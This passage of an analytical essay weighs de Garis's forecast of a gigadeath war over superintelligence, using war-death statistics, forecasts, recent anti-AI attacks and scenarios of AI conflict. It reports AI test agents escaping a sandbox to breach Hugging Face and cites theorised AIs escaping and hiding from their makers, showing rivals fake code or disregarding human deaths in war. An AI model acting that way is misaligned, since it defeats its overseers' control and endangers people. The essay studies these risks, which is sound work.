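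Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion from the waiting times between very large conflicts. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied widely, so a few decades without one is weak evidence of anything. They also object to Pinker's practice of scaling old death tolls up to today's population, since it makes ancient wars look larger and so tends to make war appear to decline. Clauset similarly argues that dividing by world population assumes a war in Yemen would be more violent if Canada had twice as many people.

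These results show that a constant risk could have produced the long peace, not that the risk is constant. As Clauset acknowledges, large wars are so rare that the tests would detect only a dramatic change. The data for the early 19th century also include few states outside Europe, which was unusually calm after Napoleon. Comparing the Europe of that time with the whole modern world could hide a decline in war. The data leave out civil wars, so the Taiping Rebellion is missing here too.

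Work from 2026 gives Pinker somewhat more support. *Pi-Change* (2026) introduces an algorithm for finding when the pattern in a series of numbers changes, and applies it to combat deaths from 1816 to 2007. The result "lent credence" to the idea that large conflicts have become less lethal over the past 80 years. However, the analysts had told the algorithm in advance that 1914 and 1939 were likely dates, so the result is less independent than it sounds. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) starts with an estimate that battle deaths changed around 1950, the year the Korean War started, and tries to make it more precise using changes in how often people used words connected with opposition to war, a measure Pinker suggested. The method works only if attitudes and battle deaths changed together, an assumption the paper describes as strong.

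One side in this dispute finds no trend and the other finds a fall, so neither finds the rising line that de Garis drew. But Richardson's model offers a better reason than that graph to expect a gigadeath war eventually.

### How large could the next one be?

The distribution Richardson proposed is a *power law*. The chance that a war reaches a given size falls by the same fraction every time the size doubles, no matter how large it already is. In symbols, the chance of a war with at least *x* deaths is proportional to

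*x*^−(*α* − 1)

where *α* measures how quickly large wars thin out. Clauset estimates *α* at 1.53, give or take 0.07, for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The exponent for the tail is therefore 0.53, and a war ten times larger is about 30% as likely. That holds between 10,000 deaths and 100,000, and again between 10 million and 100 million.

Clauset shows how strange this pattern is by applying it to human height, which doesn't follow it. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few thousand people might never learn that the giants existed. Similarly, we can learn little about the largest wars from a long record of small ones.

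The Second World War killed 16,634,907 people in battle, by the count Clauset uses. Given that a war is at least that large, the chance that it kills more than a billion in battle is

(1,000,000,000 ÷ 16,634,907)^−0.53 ≈ 0.11

or roughly one in nine. The uncertainty in *α* stretches this from about one in seven to one in twelve. Clauset's model also gives a 43% chance of at least one war as large as the Second World War in any century. Together these figures imply about a 6% chance per century of a war with a billion battle deaths.

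The one-in-nine figure can't be taken at face value, because a power law has no upper limit and so allows wars that kill more people than exist. About a third of the wars in this calculation that pass a billion battle deaths also pass 8.3 billion, the number of people alive. Deleting these impossible wars lowers the answer to about one in thirteen.

Cirillo and Taleb handle the limit more carefully. They rescale death tolls so that the world's population, which they took as 7.2 billion, becomes infinity, fit a distribution with no upper limit to the rescaled numbers, and then convert the results back. The rescaling changes the tolls of most wars only slightly, but its effect is large near the limit. A billion deaths becomes 1.08 billion, while 7 billion becomes nearly 26 billion. The cap therefore makes the death of almost everyone much less likely but hardly affects the odds of a gigadeath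 war.

Their method also shows that the average toll of past wars is a poor estimate of the underlying average. After scaling tolls to today's population, they found that conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths had killed an average of 17.7 million people, while the fitted curve implied an average of 36.9 million. The curve's average is higher because it accounts for very large wars that are possible but have not happened.

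Clauset's estimate also needs an upward correction, because it counts only battle deaths and a gigadeath war's toll includes civilians. The Second World War killed about 66 million people, four times its battle deaths. At that ratio, a war would kill a billion people with only about 250 million battle deaths, and the chance of such a war rises from one in nine to nearly one in four. Cirillo and Taleb already include civilians, and their fit to unscaled deaths gives a chance of about one in six.

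These answers all extend a curve far beyond the largest war on record. The data stop at 17 million battle deaths, so they can't show whether the tail starts falling faster somewhere above that. The model also draws the size of every war from the same distribution, whoever is fighting. A war between the United States and China might kill a billion people, but El Salvador and Honduras could not have killed that many in their short war in 1969.

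Wars fought with cannons and horses are also a poor guide to wars fought with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons let a war grow very large very quickly, and famine could add to the toll after the fighting stopped. But the weapons also give leaders a strong reason to stop early. On balance, they could make mid-sized wars rarer and the deadliest wars more common, but past wars can't show whether they do, because two states with large nuclear arsenals have never fought an all-out war.

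The political scientist Bear Braumoeller took the power law more literally than most. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he found no long-term decline in war, and no sign that small wars had become less likely to turn into big ones. According to the Mershon Center, a research institute at Ohio State University, he estimated that if people go on fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance that battle deaths in at least one war over the next 100 years will exceed 1% of the world's population. One percent is now 83 million people, five times the battle deaths of the Second World War. If the ratio of civilian to battle deaths were the same as in that war, the total would be about 330 million, still well short of a billion.

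### Published odds of a great-power war

Historians count about two general wars among the great powers per century over the last 500 years, though the average across several scholars' lists is one and a half. Two per century is a 2% chance each year. If that rate still holds, the chance of at least one such war in the 77 years from 2023 to the end of the century is 1 − 0.98⁷⁷, or 79%.

Clare's published estimate is 45%, because it allows for the possibility that the risk has fallen. Clare began with 65% confidence that the yearly risk was still 2%, and 35% that it had dropped to 0.4%. Seventy-seven years without a great-power war had a 21% chance of happening under the higher risk and a 73% chance under the lower one, so Clare updated to about 35% for the higher risk and 65% for the lower. The chance of war over the next 77 years is 79% under the higher risk and 27% under the lower, and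 the weighted average is 45%.

The result isn't very sensitive to the starting weights. Clare tried 40% and 80% confidence that the risk was unchanged and got 35% and 55%. The four-fifths drop is a judgement rather than a measurement, and assuming that nuclear weapons had cut the risk by 95% would give a lower answer.

80,000 Hours gives a chance of about 30% that, by 2050, there will be a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. This definition is much broader than the one for the general wars in the 500-year count, which involved most of the great powers and killed a far larger share of their people. The Korean War would meet it, since American and Chinese armies fought each other there. Clare says that the 30% is not the chance of a third world war.

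Other forecasts from the same profile come closer to that picture. In March 2023, users of the prediction site Metaculus gave a 20% chance of a third world war before 2050, defined as a war that kills more than 10 million people and involves a large part of the world's economy or population. They also gave an 11% chance of a global thermonuclear war by 2070. In a survey of 50 experts, the median answer was a 5% chance that a nuclear conflict would kill more than 80 million people within 20 years. If that risk stays constant, it comes to about 18.5% over 80 years. Clare puts little weight on the survey because its publishers don't identify the experts or say how they questioned them.

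None of these events has to kill a billion people. Clare expects the next great-power war to kill fewer than a million, as most wars do, but puts the chance of an extinction-level war this century at 0.025% to 1%. Clare considers a war that kills 800 million, just short of a gigadeath, about three times as likely, which implies a chance of 0.075% to 3%. The low end comes from adding up guesses about particular weapons. The high end is somewhat below what Braumoeller's model gives, because Clare doubts that a curve fitted to past wars still holds for one a hundred times larger.

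## Have the two hostile camps he predicted appeared?

The two hostile camps that de Garis predicted have mostly not appeared. He expected the war itself in the second half of the century, so its absence in 2026 is weak evidence against his forecast. The earlier steps of the forecast are easier to check.

| De Garis's step | The record to the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| The public takes alarm | Many Americans worry about AI, often for reasons other than extinction |
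| Parties form around the question | No significant party; existing parties argue over it |
| Sabotage and assassination | Vandalism, many threats and two serious attacks, but no deaths |
| A worldwide ban | A campaign for one |
| Builders evade the ban | No ban to evade |
| War | None |

### Who would welcome a successor?

De Garis's Cosmists would build artilects even at the risk of human extinction, and a few prominent people have said things that lean that way. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, announced a talk in 2023 by saying that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority decides for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the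 most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. He allowed that those beings might be augmented humans, and said people could choose to see them as offspring and be proud of them.

This is a forecast of succession and a recommended attitude toward it. It gives nobody a reason to fight, because someone who thinks succession is inevitable can wait for it.

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, goes a little further. Its founders wrote in 2022 that it had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls an argument at a party in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defended digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella hopes for a "worthy successor", a machine so capable and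 so valuable in itself that people would gladly let it decide the future, but he also wants international governance of the race to build one. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, but he uses "Cosmist" to describe a broad philosophy of growth and discovery.

These people don't amount to a camp. No large AI company says it aims to replace humanity, and the public shows little support even for developing AI quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Many of those 5% may just want better medicine or cheaper software. De Garis's lecture audiences split about evenly, but he asked them a different question.

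### What is the public afraid of?

In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis expected the alarm to start among the owners of household robots, but it has come without the robots. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults that spring, 80% thought the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly.

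Neither question mentions extinction. The Future of Life Institute's survey came closer. In it, 64% of respondents wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable, but that figure combines the two groups. The institute was also campaigning for a prohibition at the time, so its wording deserves some caution.

Much of the anger is about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. In September 2026, nearly nine in ten Americans told CNN that they were more worried than excited about the growing number of data centres, according to ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*. Residents complain about electricity bills and water. People can worry about data centres without having thought about superintelligence, so the figure doesn't show how many share the Terrans' fear.

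### Parties, petitions and a lawsuit

No significant party has formed for or against superintelligence. Japan's Team Mirai, which the AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded in 2025, has won seats in parliament, but it focuses mainly on using technology to improve government. World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳* reports that data centres became an issue that crossed party lines in the 2026 US midterm elections. This should slow the formation of hostile camps, since each party has voters on both sides of the question.

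AI companies and their leaders have funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that prefers light national rules to differing state laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation.

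The most direct call for a ban came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump. Under these conditions a signatory can still hope to see superintelligence built one day, whereas de Garis's Terrans accept only zero risk. Much of the dispute is about pace, which is also in the title of a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

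No government has adopted the prohibition. Some local governments have halted new data centres for their own reasons. St. Charles, Missouri, began a one-year halt in August 2025.

In de Garis's manuscript, the ban follows a series of accidents with machines. A roughly similar accident happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment, connected to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair competition law, according to ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por supuestos riesgos al público* (2026). Bonta's office counts at least 80 such incidents and argues that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, because it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a faulty environment. OpenAI rejects this account. Bonta dismissed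 the talk of science fiction and blamed a company culture that puts growth before safety, so he is treating OpenAI as a careless manufacturer rather than an enemy of the species.

There is no ban, so nobody has had to build in secret. The closest parallel is the smuggling of AI chips past American export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. This suggests that some people would get around a ban, at least at first. But smugglers work for money, and smuggling doesn't require the secret society or the asteroid in his prediction.

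### Builders who share the fear

The Cosmists accept the risk of extinction, but many people who build AI today say they are trying to avoid it. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that year, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

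Some critics think the companies talk about extinction to impress investors or to shape regulation in their favour. Altman complained about this at a New York Times conference in November 2026, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). He said people accuse OpenAI of trying to capture regulators or slow innovation when it talks a lot about precautions, and beg it not to kill everyone when it talks only about speed.

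At the same event, Altman and Brockman defended "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems early and often, because some risks show up only in real use. Brockman thought it would be far more frightening to finish a powerful system in isolation and then switch it on. Altman also said that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work after the Hugging Face attack. Supporters of a prohibition can answer that iteration works only as long as every failure is survivable. Both sides want to avoid killing everyone, but they disagree about which route is less likely to do so.

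The dispute could still cause harm. A parent who thinks the companies are risking her children's lives may not care that people at those companies are worried too. But it's much easier to compromise over inspections and the speed of AI development than over whether machines should replace humanity.

### Attacks and threats

The forecast has been more accurate about violence. De Garis expected opponents to assassinate the heads of AI companies and set fire to robot factories. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate alight. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where they say he was threatening to burn down the building. According to court documents quoted in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), he had written about "our impending extinction". The authorities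 say he also carried a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

Nobody was hurt. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder and other crimes. He pleaded not guilty. His lawyer and parents say he was in a severe mental health crisis and call the event a property crime at most, according to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*. Gunfire also struck Altman's home within days, according to *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026), but the gunfire alone doesn't show a political motive.

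Four days before the Molotov attack, a gunman fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. A note left behind read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district, with his support. Police had reported no arrest by late October.

McCabe (2026) classifies both attacks as terrorism in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. But McCabe found no organisation behind them and no evidence of a campaign in which one attacker inspires the next, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). The motives differed too. Moreno-Gama wrote about extinction, while the Indianapolis gunman's note was about data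 centres.

Other people have attacked property. In September 2026, about ten people smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and sprayed graffiti that included "burn the data centers" (Wilkins 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). By early that month, vandals across the United States had destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's AI-equipped number-plate cameras. The cameras' opponents mostly object to surveillance, so these attacks on cameras are weak evidence of a movement against superintelligence.

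Threats are far more common than attacks. OpenAI locked down its headquarters in November 2025 because someone once associated with the protest group Stop AI had reportedly expressed interest in hurting its employees. In April 2026, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone, and the encounter ended without violence or an arrest (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*). CNN found that American police had investigated threats connected with data centres more than 100 times in about a year, though few led to violence. Workers fled an Amazon site in Manassas, Virginia, after finding a note about pipe bombs, but there were no bombs.

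Counts of threats also include threats that people didn't mean. In December 2026, South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. He had apparently been joking after the chatbot's answers annoyed him, and the police found no explosives, according to The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*.

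The main campaign groups condemned the attack on Altman's home. "We do not condone any violence whatsoever," Stop AI said in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026). Co-founder Valerie Sizemore said Moreno-Gama had asked on the group's chat server whether he could discuss violence against AI founders. The moderators told him this would get him banned, and he never came back. PauseAI, which wants a temporary halt to AI development, said he had posted on its public server but had never been a member. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, said the group exists to offer people "a peaceful, democratic path".

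Others blamed the campaigners' language. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "out of control", and the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt said that talk of extinction radicalizes vulnerable people, according to The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, argued that irresponsible criticism has consequences, but some of the company's technical staff publicly disagreed. A frightening warning could well push an unstable person toward violence, but that doesn't settle whether the warning is true or whether people should stop giving it.

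De Garis argued that passions would run higher than in earlier wars because the survival of the species would be at stake. So far, people who fear for the species have overwhelmingly responded by writing, marching and signing statements. The suspect in one serious attack wrote about extinction, which is alarming, but one attack is very little violence for such a widely expressed fear.

McCabe instead sees the danger in opponents deciding that peaceful methods can't work. The African National Congress, for example, turned to sabotage in 1961, after South African police shot protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the organisation. On this view, parties that argue about AI give angry people an alternative to violence like shooting at councillors. De Garis treated the formation of parties as a step toward war, but it may be closer to a safeguard.

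### Bombing a data centre to enforce a ban

The nearest real counterpart to the Terran first strike is a policy that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed to governments in Time magazine in March 2023. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. Governments would track sales of advanced chips and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, the members should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Nuclear-armed allies should also be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange".

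Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so the first one built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, wherever its makers lived. A treaty that let one country opt out would protect no one. They suggest requiring an international authority to monitor anyone who owns more than a set number of chips, with a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024.

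They also consider a nuclear power that thinks the danger is nonsense and starts building a data centre. They say the treaty's members should explain that they are terrified, ask it to stop, and offer it a place in the treaty on equal terms. If it carries on, the members should destroy the data centre by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional bombing. They should do so even if it threatens nuclear retaliation, because "datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons".

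As in the Terran plan, the attack has to come before the machine exists. But the Terrans purge millions of people for what they believe and might build. Yudkowsky and Soares want states to destroy a building, after a warning that lets its owners avoid the attack by complying. The strike would probably kill some people, but that is not its purpose.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes lawful force from private violence. In a note he added to the Time article, he admitted that laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and gave shooting a city councillor over planning rules as an example of violence he did not endorse. Three years later, someone shot at Gibson's front door over a zoning decision. An enforced treaty would also bind every company, whereas killing one executive would leave the others free to continue.

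A nuclear power might respond to the bombing with nuclear weapons, and the attempt to save humanity could then kill billions. Yudkowsky replies that he never proposed nuclear strikes, and that the members should accept that risk because the alternative is worse. He and Soares also want the threat to be so clear in advance that nobody has to carry it out.

For this to work, the target would only have to believe the threat, not share their fear of AI. But a threat to bomb a nuclear power is hard to believe. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the three targets had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. A government that knew this history might reasonably keep building AI.

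The case for a strike also depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. If bombing the data centre carries a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills two billion people, the expected toll is 200 million deaths, or 2.4% of the world's 8.30 billion people. If only people now alive count, the strike is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 2.4 percentage points. If the strike carries a 50% chance of a war that kills five billion, it has to lower the chance of extinction by about 30 points.

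Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, so they could accept either loss. Someone who puts the danger at 5%, like the median researcher in the 2023 survey, could accept the first only if the strike removed about half of the danger, and could never accept the second. Even someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger has to ask whether the country would rebuild underground, in which case the strike might delay the danger by only a year or two.

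No government has adopted the proposal, but it is the part of today's dispute that could most plausibly lead to the billions of deaths de Garis predicted, because it involves states with nuclear weapons.

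## What kinds of war do writers on AI catastrophe describe?

In de Garis's war, people fight each other over whether to build superintelligent machines. A war that began with an airstrike on a forbidden data centre would be of the same kind. Most later writers on AI catastrophe describe other wars, which differ in who fights, what they fight over, and how people would die.

| Who fights | Over what | Deaths the writers expect |
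|---|---|---|
| People against people | Whether to build superintelligence | Billions, on de Garis's forecast |
| States against states | Who builds it first | Possibly a nuclear war, usually with no figure |
| States against states | Older quarrels, with AI weapons | Few enough to survive from drones alone, far more if the war turns nuclear |
| AI systems against each other | Resources, or control of the world | Possibly everyone, mostly as bystanders |
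| Humans against AI systems | Power, or survival | Possibly everyone, usually with no figure |

Of these writers, only de Garis makes billions of deaths his central forecast. The others mostly argue that a war could happen, or is more likely than people assume, without specifying a death toll.

### What happened to de Garis's idea

Sotala and Yampolskiy cite de Garis in five places in their survey of several hundred works on AGI risk. In one, they list him among writers who think AGI might cause a catastrophe. In another, they cite him to support the point that limits on AGI research in some countries might encourage others to go faster, because whoever builds AGI first could gain so much. In a third, they cite his argument against merging with machines.

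The fourth comes under the heading "Let them kill us", where they credit de Garis with the view that human extinction might not matter, because one planet's inhabitants are insignificant on a cosmic scale and more intelligent machines would be an improvement. They reply, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that intelligence is not the same as value, since a civilization of brilliant machines might have no consciousness, humour or love. This is a fair answer to de Garis's Cosmist views, but a reader who read about him only here would not guess that he called himself a Terran in public.

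Sotala and Yampolskiy give de Garis's war one sentence, in a discussion of whether to outlaw AGI. They also cite a similar argument by the bioethicist George Annas and colleagues, who expected genetic engineering to end in war between unmodified people and "posthumans", and therefore wanted to ban cloning and inheritable modifications. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that the same reasoning could apply to AGI. But de Garis's prediction is at best an awkward argument for a ban, because in his 2001 manuscript the ban comes before the war and drives the Cosmists to arm in secret.

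The survey doesn't include how likely the war is or how many people it would kill, largely because it is limited to unintended harm. That limit leaves out a war that both sides choose to fight.

### Sorting catastrophes by power and agency

A later classification has more room for war. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, arrange several dozen scenarios in a large table. The rows show how powerful the AI is:

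- *Narrow AI* includes present systems and the "robotic brains" that might soon run drones and household robots.
- *Young AI* is above most humans but below superintelligence. It has begun to improve itself, and it may have to escape from its makers and hide from them.
- *Mature AI* has taken control of the Earth and may later spread through the galaxy.

The columns show whose agency causes the disaster. Humans may cause it through error or terror, or by accepting a small risk of catastrophe for profit. It may also come from the AI's bugs or goals, from a bad fit between an AI and the people who made it, or from many agents interacting, as in an arms race. A final group covers disasters that nobody's agency causes. For example, an AI that only answers questions might give advice that looks good but turns out to be ruinous.

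The power of the AI gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare, and the location of agency suggests whom to regulate or watch.

This table lists examples of war under several categories. A wrong command to a robotic army comes under human error, swarms of killer drones under human terror, an AI that kills people to gain world domination under the AI's agency, and a cold war between two AIs under the interaction of many agents. None of the examples is a war between people over whether to build AI. The classification covers only catastrophes that end in extinction or the collapse of civilization, so it would exclude a war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild.

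Turchin and Denkenberger complain that many AI risks are "orphaned", meaning that someone once raised them but researchers no longer discuss them. They suggest that fashion and quarrels between groups of researchers cause this. De Garis's war fits the description rather well, though it may also be neglected because people read the argument and found it weak. Parts of the argument have survived without his name. The idea of striking before the machine exists reappears in proposals to enforce a treaty by bombing and in work on rivalry between states.

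### States with AI weapons

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the economist James Miller argued that a country losing the race to AGI might launch a nuclear first strike, even if the retaliation would kill most of its own people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count war among the three main dangers of such a race. Scholars of international relations worry most about this kind of AI war.

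States might also use AI to fight wars over older kinds of disputes, such as those over an island or a border. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an arms race in cheap drones that find and kill people on their own. They write that such drones could become weapons of mass destruction and that the race might end in an accidental global war. They see fewer barriers to escalation than with nuclear weapons, partly because an attacker could send drones anonymously or make them look like someone else's.

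They still think drones are more likely to make the world unstable than to cause a global catastrophe by themselves, and production figures support this view. In 2024, President Zelensky said that Ukraine could build four million drones a year. At that rate, if each drone killed one person, killing a billion people would take 250 years. Factories could grow enormously, but an enemy would notice and start shooting drones down.

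Nuclear weapons are a much more direct way to kill a billion people. Turchin and Denkenberger worry that an AI planning nuclear strategy might choose a dangerous way to "win", such as a pre-emptive strike. They point to Cold War false alarms. In 1983, Soviet computers showed incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false. A system that could launch without him might have fired in response.

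Armed forces have reasons to reduce human control over their weapons. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe missile defences whose operators have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. If one side in a war gives its machines more freedom so that they react faster, the other side has little choice but to do the same. Sotala and Yampolskiy also report Miller's suggestion that someone on the losing side of a war might release an AGI they knew to be dangerous, because even a small chance that it would save them is better than near-certain death. A war between states could in this way turn into a war with an AI.

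In November 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among several explanations. One was a war between humans that developments in AI had made possible or worse. The others included a hostile superintelligence, a gradual loss of human influence, and deliberate misuse outside war. The 75 researchers who replied gave widely varying answers, and no explanation was a clear favourite.

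So in 2020 these researchers didn't regard war as a fringe possibility. But the survey doesn't measure how likely war is in absolute terms. For example, someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and attributed a tenth of that to war would put the chance of a catastrophe through war at 0.5%. The question also excluded any war that killed billions without ruining humanity's future.

### AI systems against each other

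Turchin and Denkenberger think researchers neglect war between AIs because most expect a single system to pull far ahead of the rest. They doubt this and offer a rough calculation. If about 100 teams are trying to build AGI, and all succeed within two years of each other at evenly spaced times, one will succeed roughly every seven days. A week may be too short for the first AI to secure control of the world, so several AIs could be gaining power at the same time.

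The answer depends almost entirely on the number of serious teams. They also count only about ten main players, and the gap is 73 days if only those matter. Another generous assumption is that the teams are evenly spaced, since one team might make a discovery that the others miss for years. But a leader might provoke its rivals into switching on systems that aren't ready, which would shorten the gap.

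A war between AIs could be fought through hacking or economic attrition. A war with physical weapons would be the most dangerous for people, who could die from fallout and a darkened sky, as people in neutral countries might in a nuclear war. People could also become hostages if one AI cares about human welfare and its rival doesn't. The rival could then threaten to release a virus that kills everyone to force the first AI to give in.

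*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, describes a scenario in which two AGIs fight each other without attacking people. In May 2030, an American AGI takes over the country's defences. Within 12 hours, a Chinese AGI concludes that this is a near-certain threat and responds. The two destroy each other invisibly, and advanced technology stops working everywhere, which returns humanity to seventeenth-century conditions.

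A war between machines that returned the world to seventeenth-century technology could be a gigadeath war even if neither side fired at a human being. At that time, the world fed only about half a billion people. Survivors would know far more about crops and disease than people did then, but if they managed to feed two billion, more than six billion others would still have no food. The weak point is the assumption that everything fails at once and for good, because engineers would still have their knowledge, paper manuals and many simple machines.

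There is also a case for expecting AIs to settle their disputes, since they might show each other their source code, check that neither intends to cheat, and combine their goals into one. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI could show fake code. Even two AIs with the goal of helping people might fight over what that means, much as Christian countries fought each other during the Reformation.

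The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* says that bargaining could also fail between people who rely on powerful but narrow AI tools, and that failed bargains may cause much larger losses than they do now. "Bargaining" here is a broad term, which *A high-level model of AI bargaining* applies to any attempt to settle a dispute over resources, from a lawsuit to talks between national AGI projects.

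Some proposals for keeping AI safe would set AIs against one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss a community of AGIs that police each other, so that if one goes wrong, the rest can stop it. They object that this works only if most of the AGIs are safe to begin with, since otherwise the AGIs might unite against humans. Even if it did work, the policing might involve a lot of fighting.

### Humans against AI systems

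The idea of a war against machines is older than computers. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed" against them, in case they came to rule over people. The most detailed modern treatment is *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) by Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Goldstein uses the *bargaining model*, a standard theory from political science, to examine when the two sides would fight.

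The model starts from a puzzle. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be a peaceful deal that both would prefer. Suppose that AI systems and humanity are disputing resources worth 1 in total, and that a war would destroy a share *d* of them and leave the rest to the winner. If the AI side would win with probability *p*, then war is worth

*p*(1 − *d*) to the AI side and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humanity.

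If the two sides are equally likely to win and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each side expects 0.4 of the original total from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 0.4. The range of such splits is always as wide as *d*, the share of resources that war destroys, so there is more room for a deal when war would be more destructive.

Goldstein thinks that three problems could stop humans and AIs from finding or keeping a deal. One is that they may disagree about who would win. Let *p*ₐ be the AI side's estimate of its own chances and *p*ₕ be humanity's estimate of the AI side's chances. No split satisfies both sides if

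*p*ₐ − *p*ₕ > *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

When *d* is 0.2, no deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of the AI side's chance of winning differ by more than 25 percentage points. This would be the case if the AI side put its chance at 70% and humans put it at 40%.

Humans and AIs would probably disagree widely about who would win a war between them. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a test into its chance of winning a war. There has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and weapons that work on people may do nothing to software. AIs might also analyse the same evidence in quite different ways. Many humans may refuse to believe that a machine could be a serious opponent, which amounts to putting their own chance of victory at 100%.

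But if a war would destroy half of what is at stake, the disagreement would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible. So in this model, two rational sides can't end up in a war they both expect to be ruinous just because each thinks it would win.

This would be good evidence against a gigadeath war if both sides counted losses the same way, but an AI might not count human deaths as a loss. Suppose a war would destroy 60% of what humans value in the disputed resources but only 10% of what the AI values. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 90% and humans put theirs at 50%, fighting is worth 0.81 to the AI and 0.20 to humans. These add up to more than 1, so no peaceful split can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting, even though the war would be a disaster for people.

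### Promises that a stronger AI would not keep

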